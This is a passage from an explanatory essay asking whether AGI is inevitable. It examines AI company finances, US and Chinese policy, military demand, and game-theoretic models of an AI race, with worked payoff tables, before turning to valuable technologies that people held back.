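A further condition is that the technology has to strengthen whoever adopts it, as guns and steamships did. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, denies in the essay Keep the Future Human that AGI would do this. He argues that racing to build it assumes that a state could control what it built, which is probably false. If he is right, competition gives no good reason to build AGI, but it would not necessarily prevent anyone from building it. Selection removes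 bad choices only after people have made them, and Dafoe's theory allows for societies that do well in economic and military competition and then collapse because they have damaged their surroundings.

### The wages that AGI could replace

Aguirre thinks that companies want AGI in particular because it could replace workers one for one, and that most of them avoid discussing this reason in public. Other kinds of AI can make workers more productive, but he says AI companies believe that a worker won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, while an employer will pay that much to replace the worker. OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work fits this view.

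Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of world income. Workers therefore earn very roughly $50 trillion a year in total. A company that captured 1 per cent of that would take in $500 billion a year.

However, how much of the replaced wages AGI's developers would keep depends on how many companies sell it. If an AI system can do a $60,000-a-year job for $5,000 a year in running costs, its only seller might charge $50,000 and keep $45,000. If several companies sell equally good systems, they will undercut each other until the price is not far above $5,000, and most of the saving will go to employers and their customers. The prospect of replacing wages is therefore a much stronger incentive for a company that expects to be the only seller than for one that expects to be one of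 five.

Employers will also pay for AI that does only parts of jobs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filings that, by the end of September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in revenue over the previous 12 months, and more than 1,900 had each brought in over $1 million. Many of these businesses use its models for tasks such as programming and accounting, without replacing whole employees one for one. This large market weakens the claim that companies need AGI to make money, although it also gives them revenue to keep trying to build it.

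### What one AI company earns and owes

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the main figures from the filing of 2 November:

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
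| Growth in revenue over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing power under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The company also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but this is a poor measure of the business's performance because most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the accounts record the increase as a loss.

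Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, still only about 0.14 per cent of the world's $50 trillion wage bill. Investors are paying for the growth they expect. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the sale overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever.

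Anthropic's accounts for the first half of the year show the effect of competition more directly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing to research and develop future models. It made an operating loss of $693 million. With the same sales and no spending on computing for future models, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion.

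If Anthropic had stopped research, it would have been very profitable for a short time, but it would not have kept the same sales for long, because customers can move to a rival with a better model. Stopping might then have ruined the company. This is the most concrete form of the third premise. But this reasoning assumes that the rivals carry on. If all the companies stopped developing new models together, each could keep selling its existing models and save most of the research bill. No company can bring this about alone, though, and one that cheated could gain a great deal. Researchers have tried to capture this situation in formal models of an AI race.

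### How existing contracts push companies forward

AI companies have to order computing power years before they know how much of it they will need. Anthropic reported total compute commitments of about $895.4 billion in a filing on 2 November and $900.9 billion in another eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

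These sums are large even for a company growing this fast. The payments due in the first 12 months are slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

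Such contracts also affect whether a new model is worth building. Suppose that a model needs $8 billion of computing power and $2 billion of other spending, and that the company expects to earn $6 billion from it. If the company has signed nothing, the project would lose $4 billion and should not go ahead. If it already has to pay for the computing power and has no better use for it, it can avoid only the other $2 billion, so going ahead leaves it $4 billion better off than stopping. An early commitment can thus make it rational to continue a project that would not have been worth starting. Historians call the general pattern technological momentum. One of Dafoe's examples is American cities that spread out to suit cars and are now hard to live in without one, although he thinks that people often exaggerate such effects.

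Still, Anthropic needs revenue to meet these contracts, and it could earn that revenue without building AGI. It could use the same data centres to run existing models for more customers, or sell cheaper and more reliable versions of them. If a government banned the training of more powerful models, the company would still owe the payments, which would give it a strong reason to lobby against the ban. But it could also move computing power from research to paying customers, if there were enough of them.

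Anthropic's managers also have some financial leeway. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the payments due over the next 12 months. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases of computing power around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. He said a company that buys too little loses customers to its competitors, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it.

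Ordinary shareholders also cannot easily force Anthropic to put profit first. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's directors could therefore decide to slow down without breaking a duty to maximise profit. They would have to weigh the commercial consequences, but they could choose to accept them.

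The pressure may soon grow. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". CNAS lists internal use as one of four markets for AI companies, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. A developer whose models speed up its own research has a reason to want better ones even without customer demand, and the advantage could compound.

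### Where the commercial pressure weakens

The argument that commercial pressure is unstoppable depends on investors continuing to pay. Anthropic's record share sale is one sign of how much outside money the industry needs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that the company's lead over its rivals might be fleeting, partly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. If even Google, one of the most profitable companies in the world, looks for outside money, the pace of development depends on investor sentiment as well as on what AI companies want.

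Some of the money also returns to the investor. A cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it on the cloud company's computers. The investor can report rising sales, and the developer gets computing power it could not otherwise afford. CNAS is concerned that such deals will leave fewer companies in control of the market. The deals also tie the companies' finances together, so if customers buy less AI than the developer hoped, the cloud company loses both a large buyer and part of its investment.

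It is also unclear how much of the profit will go to whoever has the best model. CNAS considers it an open question how far customers will settle for cheap, "good enough" models that many companies can supply. Anthropic has already had to lower its prices, and between the second and third quarters, discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off its revenue growth. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also make it harder to profit from having the best model. A company that is behind can start from one of these, or learn from what the leaders have published, and avoid much of the cost of finding out what works.

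Cheap copying has two opposite effects on whether AGI is inevitable. It reduces the reward for getting there first, because a company that spends $100 billion on a breakthrough may have only a few months to charge high prices for it. Investors who expected this would put up less money, and progress at the frontier would slow. But cheap copying also means more groups could take the last steps once someone else has paid for the earlier ones, which makes AGI harder to stop. Which effect is larger probably depends on how expensive the last steps turn out to be.

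Dafoe's mechanism can work against the companies trying hardest to build AGI. Groups that spend their resources badly lose out to competitors, including those that bet too much on a technology too early. If AGI takes ten years longer than investors expect, the companies that bet heavily on it may fail, while those that sold modest AI products at a profit survive. These failures would delay AGI without any government having decided to, and they would show that commercial pressure can reverse. They would not show that AGI is impossible or that nobody will ever build it.

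### What the American government wants

Governments can keep development going when markets would not, so the third premise depends heavily on governments' aims. In July 2025, the White House set out American policy in *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Its measures include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, support for open-weight models, wider use of AI in government and the armed forces, and exports of American AI to allies.

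This is a race, but most of those measures would make just as much sense if AGI were impossible. A country can lead in chips, data centres and exports by selling AI that never matches humans across the board. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for AGI more directly. In November 2024 it recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted the government itself to pursue AGI, whereas the Action Plan mostly removes obstacles for companies that have their own reasons to pursue it.

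CNAS thinks this reliance on companies distinguishes AI from earlier technologies with military uses. The American government built the first nuclear weapons and only later let private firms run power stations. With AI, private firms are leading development while people are still learning what the technology can do and what dangers it brings. CNAS names three American interests: preventing misuse, keeping AI systems under control, and staying ahead of competitors, above all China. It accepts that these can conflict, because a government may neglect the risks in its hurry to stay ahead, or fall behind if it pauses to deal with them.

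Democratic governments face pressure from voters wary of AI as well as from foreign competition. In one poll that CNAS cites, 57 per cent of Americans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. Local campaigns against new data centres have followed. CNAS cautions that this opposition may not change policy, because Americans have disliked social media companies for years without regulating them much. Still, Dafoe's theory does not imply that foreign competition must outweigh domestic pressure in any particular decade.

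### Whether China is racing for AGI

The case for continuing to develop AGI often rests on the claim that China would not stop. Amodei argued in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. Whether they would depends partly on what China's leaders want, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Several Chinese official statements suggest an interest in AGI, but their wording is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any large language model. In most official documents, the context does not show whether the writer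 means a machine that matches humans or a chatbot that can handle many subjects.

Some of China's most capable AI developers say explicitly that they want to build AGI, as their American rivals do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's primary objective in February 2025, when Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Both men also want to attract researchers and investors, as do the American executives who make similar statements.

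China's national policy has put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with industrial applications as a large part of the programme. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030 in areas including science, industry and public services. A country could meet these adoption targets without training the world's most capable model.

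Someone who believes in a race to AGI can reasonably reply that wide adoption pays for frontier research. They can also reply that a government would be unlikely to announce a secret military programme, but any claim about a hidden project needs positive evidence.

It is also hard to tell from spending how hard China is racing. Alibaba's three-year budget was smaller than the payments Anthropic alone has to make in the 12 months from September 2026. But the figures date from different years, computing costs differ between the two countries, and American restrictions on exports of advanced chips limit what Chinese companies can buy. China may be spending less and still be trying to win.

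Most likely, the Chinese state has mainly pursued AI adoption and technological independence, while several Chinese laboratories have pursued AGI with its approval. The American arrangement is fairly similar, in that the government wants national leadership and the companies want AGI. The two countries compete over chips, markets, talent and military power, but public evidence does not establish that either government has made it a goal to reach AGI first.

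This matters for the third premise because a rival that wants AI in its factories would react differently to American restraint from one that wants AGI whatever the consequences. China might agree to limits on the most powerful systems if it could keep deploying ordinary ones. But its laboratories could continue working towards AGI because nobody in the government had decided to stop them. And if American leaders act as if China is racing to build AGI, Chinese leaders may conclude that they need to.

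### Military demand for useful AI and for AGI

Armed forces have uses for AI that falls well short of AGI. They want software that can find targets in satellite pictures, steer drones when an enemy jams their radio signals, plan the movement of supplies and search for weaknesses in computer networks. None of these tasks requires a system that can also write a novel or do legal work. CNAS notes that American forces already use AI in their operations. Armed forces can test such a system on a known task and refuse to buy it if it fails.

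Military customers may prefer less general systems. A commander needs to know what a weapon will do, and a highly autonomous system that can pursue many goals in many ways is harder to predict. CNAS expects governments to be more risk-averse than consumers when they buy AI, which could push developers towards reliability. Rising military spending on AI therefore does not, by itself, show that militaries want AGI.

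Aguirre still believes this demand exists. He says that when certain military and intelligence leaders discuss AGI in private, they talk about getting it first, not about avoiding its dangers, because they fear that whoever succeeds will have an insurmountable advantage. He offers no record of such conversations, so readers have to judge how likely they are. Some officials in Washington or Beijing very probably think this way, but it is much less certain that they control budgets.

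The advantage may also be less sudden. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies, which people can use and improve throughout the economy, affect military power broadly and after a long delay, with much of the effect coming through civilian industry. They compare AI with electricity, one such technology, which changed warfare through factories, communications and many other applications. The armies that gained most could draw on a strong electrical industry at home. If AI follows this pattern, a country that reached AGI a year late but spread AI widely through its economy might end up stronger than the country that got there first.

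AGI could spread faster than electricity did, because a system that matched humans across cognitive work might design its own applications and train the engineers who install it. A state that could run millions of copies of such a system would not have to wait for a generation of workers to learn new methods, although it would still have to build the factories and weapons. Military planners who take this possibility seriously have a reason to want AGI early, despite electricity's slow adoption.

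Even without such planners, military demand for useful AI can bring AGI closer. Military AI and AGI development rely on the same chips, data centres and general-purpose models, so an army that pays a company for help with logistics may be funding part of its next frontier model. Governments that see AI companies as strategic assets may also hesitate to restrict them or let them fail. CNAS warns that a dominant AI provider could become "too big to fail", which would weaken the government's power over it. A government could then end up protecting a company's pursuit of AGI without having decided to pursue AGI itself.

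## The race to AGI as a game between rivals

Whether an AI company or a country would fall behind by slowing down depends on what its rivals do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who call AGI inevitable often appeal to one of its best-known examples, the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. If the race to AGI has this structure, rational rivals will race even though they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Whether it has this structure depends on what the rivals expect to gain and lose.

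### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a simple game between two countries. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between baseline and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. Accelerated development is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country then develops AGI.

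The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the value of adopting an AGI that someone else developed. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the baseline country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

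One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| Its own choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose that the rival chooses baseline. Subtracting the top entry in that column from the bottom one shows that accelerating changes the country's payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

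Accelerating raises the country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The country does better to accelerate if the product of these two is greater than c, and to stay at baseline if it is smaller.

Now suppose that the rival accelerates. Both entries in that column contain −c, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever A is greater than B. The country suffers the disaster whatever it does, and accelerating improves its chance of being first, so accelerating is always the best reply, however terrible the disaster.

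For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The threshold for c is then (0.5 − 0.3)(10 − 2) = 1.6. The payoffs to the two countries, with Country 1's first, are:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3.4, 6.6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 6.6, 3.4 | 4.6, 1.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

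When c is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. By accelerating, a country gets 6.6 instead of 6 if its rival stays at baseline, and 5 instead of 3.4 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would have gotten 6 if both had stayed at baseline.

When c is 3, a country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4.6. Both staying at baseline is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Both accelerating is also an equilibrium, because a country that slowed down alone would see its payoff fall from 3 to 1.4. This is a coordination game, in which the countries keep to the better outcome only if each expects the other to stay at baseline.

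The payoffs also determine how much trust the good outcome requires. A country should choose baseline if it thinks its rival is more than 1.6/c likely to do the same. This threshold is 80 per cent when c is 2, about 53 per cent when c is 3 and 16 per cent when c is 10. A worse disaster therefore makes cooperation easier, but it never changes the best reply to a rival that is certain to accelerate.

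Countries might still be able to stop racing even if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 1, a treaty that imposed a penalty of more than 0.6 on any country that accelerated would remove the temptation to cheat on a cautious rival. A penalty of more than 1.6 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. The game does not model whether anyone could detect cheating and impose such a penalty.

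### Why cooperation can fail as AGI approaches

Countries can revise their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p. If it doesn't, the countries collect a smaller payoff from ordinary progress in AI and play again. Each receives C if both chose baseline and D if both accelerated. If only one accelerated, that country receives F.

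In one version, each country picks a strategy at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives. Both choosing baseline is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The right-hand side is how much more a country earns each round by staying at baseline. The bracket on the left is what accelerating would gain it when AGI arrives, and this gain counts for more as AGI becomes more likely to arrive.

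In the example with c = 1, the bracket is 0.6. Suppose that caution earns an extra 0.1 a round, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left-hand side is about 0.07 and cooperation holds. Cooperation fails once that chance exceeds about 14 per cent, and at 50 per cent the left-hand side is 0.6.

Accelerating may well earn more in the short run, however, and then cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma needs a threat behind it. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever. Neither country breaks the agreement as long as

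p(F − D) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c + (p / (1 − p))(C − D).

Here the immediate gain from cheating is on the left, and the lasting cost of ending cooperation is on the right. With c = 1, C = 2, D = 1 and F = 3, a country's total expected payoff is:

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | If it keeps the agreement | If it breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 7.8 |
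| 80% | 6.5 | 6.9 |

A rival that breaks an agreement while AGI is far off can expect many rounds of poor returns as punishment, but if AGI is close, there may be no later round in which to punish it. This supports the fear that an agreement could hold for years and then collapse when AGI seemed near.

But that fear depends on c being small. If c is 3 and nothing else in the example changes, keeping the agreement is always better, however near AGI is, because the disaster outweighs anything a country could gain by cheating. In the version without punishment, a nearer AGI can encourage cooperation. If c is 3 and accelerating earns an extra 0.5 a round, countries will cooperate only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above about 26 per cent, because otherwise the extra earnings are likely to last a long time before any disaster. Leaders who became convinced that AGI was close might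 therefore race harder or start to cooperate, depending on how dangerous they thought it was.

### Rivals who deploy at a loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to discourage a race. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to deploy an AGI. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

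Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and I is the leader's investment. D now stands for the loss to each rival from a catastrophe.

Let V = 25, S = 0, π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10. The leader's expected payoff is 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, so deploying loses on average. The follower's expected payoff is −20, because it gets none of the benefit and faces the same risk of catastrophe. A rival that must either lead or follow will therefore lead, even though it expects to lose 10. If D doubles to 200, the expected payoffs fall to −30 and −40, and leading is still better by 10.

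Leading beats following when V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that is 12.5 in this example and does not depend on D. But deploying is worth it in its own right only when V exceeds 37.5, or 62.5 if D is 200. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan infers that "warning shots", disasters too small to end civilisation, would not slow the race. Everyone might learn from them that D is larger than they had thought, but D cancels out. Warning shots could even speed up the race if each rival believes that its own AGI would be safer than the other's, because a larger D then gives each a stronger reason to build AGI first.

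These results differ from RAND's mainly because Tan compares leading with following but never with both rivals waiting. In the example, both waiting would give each rival 0, which is much better than −10. Tan omits this comparison on the grounds that the race has already begun and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This amounts to using only the right-hand column of RAND's table, where c cancels as well. In the full table, a warning shot that raised c from 1 to 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The countries might still fail to coordinate, but neither would gain by racing if the other waited.

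A warning shot could matter even in Tan's own model, because it might change people's estimate of π as well as D. Accidents usually teach people something about how likely a technology is to fail. If an accident convinced both rivals that an AGI had only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, the value at which they would rush to deploy would double from 12.5 to 25.

Sharing the AGI's value would also discourage rushing. If the follower were guaranteed 40 per cent of it in the example, neither side would rush until V reached 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two sides combined. Tan sets S close to zero because he expects AGI to give its first owner complete dominance. That assumption fits superintelligence better than human-level AI, whose benefits a rival might share or soon copy.

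D cancels only because the catastrophe is shared. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race in which a company that develops AI unsafely risks only its own winnings. If companies must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both choose unsafe when the risk of losing everything is below about 51 per cent. Above about 92 per cent, both choose safe, and in between either outcome is stable. Tan would try to make some of the shared risk private by requiring developers to post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate.

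### When one side's caution makes a difference

In RAND's model, a cautious country suffers the full loss c if its rival accelerates, even if the cautious country develops AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Each of n teams has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

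The result also depends on two other numbers. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of capability, µ, is the top of the range from which the teams' capabilities are drawn at random. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

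If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ / (en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
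| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that learn they are level have a reason to cut corners. Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capabilities, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

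A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that learning about rivals can lower the risk as well as raise it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Information can also help rivals keep an agreement, since a grim trigger works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues leave this out because the teams in their model choose once and have no agreement to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to hold back together. Secrecy may therefore make an uncontrolled race safer but harder to end.

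The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter can also make restraint worthwhile against a rival that is racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use it in a game about superintelligence, where two states each decide to race or pause. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15 per cent, and a winner that paused never does. For two equally capable states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas give three ranges:

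- If a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- Between 1.59 and 8.86 times, both racing and both pausing are stable.
- Above 8.86 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

RAND's model has no equivalent of the last range, which exists here because a state that pauses still has about an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, and a win by the pausing state would be safe. Pausing therefore reduces the danger to everyone. It is doubtful that real restraint would do this, since a government that had truly stopped work on superintelligence would not win 18 per cent of the time.

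### Firms that divide their resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between moving fast and making their AI safe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, which makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

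There is also a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This is the same reasoning as Tan's, but here it applies only when the market is crowded. It would explain how the head of an AI company could sincerely warn about AGI and ask for regulation while continuing to build it.

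Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three developers. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number, since that depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how much each firm values winning.

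Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Abraham and colleagues about what happens when one firm or country slows down first. If one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, if one country committed to the baseline speed, its rival would do best to choose the faster speed and receive a payoff of 6.6. RAND's countries have only two speeds to choose from, so they cannot respond to a slower rival by slowing down slightly.

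### When it is better to come second

All these races depend on first place being worth more than second. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing. Even a modest correction can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. In RAND's example, raising B from 2 to 6 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, so a cost of 1 is then enough to make that change.

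If B is greater than A, there is a second-mover advantage. Let A = 10, B = 12, x = 0.3 and c = 1. Against a baseline rival, a country gets 11 from baseline and 9.6 from accelerating. Against an accelerating rival it gets 10.4 from baseline and 10 from accelerating. Baseline is better in both cases, so nobody races. (RAND's appendix connects this case with the game of chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but the payoffs don't produce one.)

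A follower can benefit from a leader by copying it or by learning from its mistakes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes copying in a model of two countries, where knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower until the follower overtakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. The first to deploy wins a larger market share, but it also shows its competitor whether the technology is safe.

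The result depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the danger is low, both firms may rush to deploy, even though they would make more money in total by waiting. When it is higher, each would rather let the other go first, and there can be too little early deployment. When it is higher still, neither deploys early. In this model, a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, so the model suits ordinary AI products better than an AGI that nobody could switch off.

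A second-mover advantage would remove the reason to rush, but it would not necessarily prevent AGI. Two countries that keep to their baseline pace are still developing it, and they may be content to do so slowly.

### What the models assume about whether AGI arrives

A model can support the claim that AGI is inevitable only if it allows for the possibility that nobody builds AGI. Several of these models do not:

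| Model | If every player is as cautious as possible |
|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still develops AGI |
| Armstrong and colleagues | One team still builds the AI, with full precautions |
| Roussel and colleagues | One state still wins, safely |
| Tan | The model does not compare deploying with both rivals waiting |
| Choi and colleagues | Firms test first, and may never deploy |

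Abraham and colleagues state that their basic game guarantees AGI. Their game with many rounds does not guarantee it by any particular date, but the chance of arrival in each round is fixed, so AGI comes eventually whatever the countries do. Accelerating changes only who is likely to get there first and how dangerous the result is, not when AGI arrives. The model can explain why two countries developing AGI would neglect safety, but it starts from the assumption that they are developing it.

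Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do let firms affect the date, since spending on speed brings AGI closer. But their result concerns firms that have entered the race, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if governments shut the race down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can hold back more easily when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. But if two equally advanced firms have already gone far enough beyond what is safe, they keep racing.

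A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a simple game in which superintelligence, rather than AGI, may never arrive. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and it is safe, that side gains W and the other loses W. If it is unsafe, both lose a larger amount, D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Building when the rival abstains is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below W / (W + D), which is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides build, while above it neither side has reason to build if the other abstains.

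The post concludes that an agreement is possible in principle, because many leaders of AI companies take the risk of disaster seriously, but both sides have to take it seriously enough. If, for example, one leader puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the first will build AGI regardless of what the second does. The second, expecting this, will build it too, since abstaining would not prevent the disaster and would give up any chance of winning. One confident leader is therefore enough to start a race, unless somebody can change that leader's mind or deter them from building it.

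## Valuable technologies that were held back

People have passed up valuable technologies many times, which is evidence against the claim that people always build what is possible and profitable. However, many of these cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looks for valuable technologies that people held back in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of ethical concerns or harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones and record how much value people gave up and what stopped them. Because the researchers search for examples of restraint, their cases can show that it happens but can't be used to estimate how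 often it does.

In March 2023 the group published three case studies, each entitled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials.

### Geoengineering

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by putting fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year directly, plus up to about $100 billion in side effects such as weaker solar power, and would bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The idea dates from 1974 or earlier, and no country has tried it.

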